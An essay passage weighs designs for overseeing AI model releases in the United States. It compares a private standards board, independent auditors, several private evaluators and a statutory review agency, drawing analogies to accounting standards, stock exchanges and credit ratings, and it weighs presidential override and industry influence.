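In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) treats Trump's post as a warning that the president would control any new AI agency. He thinks the warning applies equally to Thune's bill, the Treasury's plan and Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to pause AI until a new cabinet agency is in place. He would rather have a private board write safety standards and independent auditors check that developers follow them.

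His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

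The same history raises a problem for his proposal. By his account, the club changed after the SEC refused to recognize its rules, and companies follow the standards because governments require them to. A private AI standard would need the same support from regulators, and in the United States those regulators now answer to the president. In the scenario, an auditor could report that the model had failed the standard, but nobody would have refused the release, so the president would have nothing to override. The developer might still hold the model back voluntarily, perhaps because customers or insurers insisted on a clean audit.

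Courts would require a public agency to supervise any private body with the power to refuse. A Cato Institute commentary warns that such close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

Federal control over stock exchanges has grown since the 1930s, when William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps, and the agency now reviews many of the exchanges' rules and decisions.

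Cato proposes splitting the work among several private evaluators. One for cybersecurity might report to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. They would write standards and run tests, while a federal agency would keep the power to stop a release. A president would find it harder to silence several evaluators than one, but would still control the agency that makes the decision. In the scenario, the model would therefore be released, with an independent report on record that it was dangerous.

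Others think that private regulation gives the companies too much influence. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI developers have to make decisions in the public interest. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for the government to set binding standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

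Industry funding is the clearest danger. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. The Council proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but funding the writing of standards entirely from neutral sources. Thomas's levy reduces the problem by spreading the cost across everyone who buys computing power, though the largest developers would still pay much of it.

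Martijn Rasser, who criticized the June shutdown, wants Congress to create a review agency by statute and better insulate it from politics. This would address the complaint that companies write their own rules and replace improvised decisions with a regular process. But *Slaughter* removed the usual means of insulating such an agency. Congress could still require published findings, written reasons and deadlines, which would make an override more visible but would not prevent it.

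Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same advantages as a private body, including freedom to hire, but he doubts that it would. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. This is a good argument about expertise, but it does little to answer Wheeler and the coalition, who worry about whose interests the engineers would serve. A private board protects its members from the president better than any of the public designs does. But it also leaves them closer to the companies they regulate, and a president in a hurry to release a model would usually have the developer on his side.
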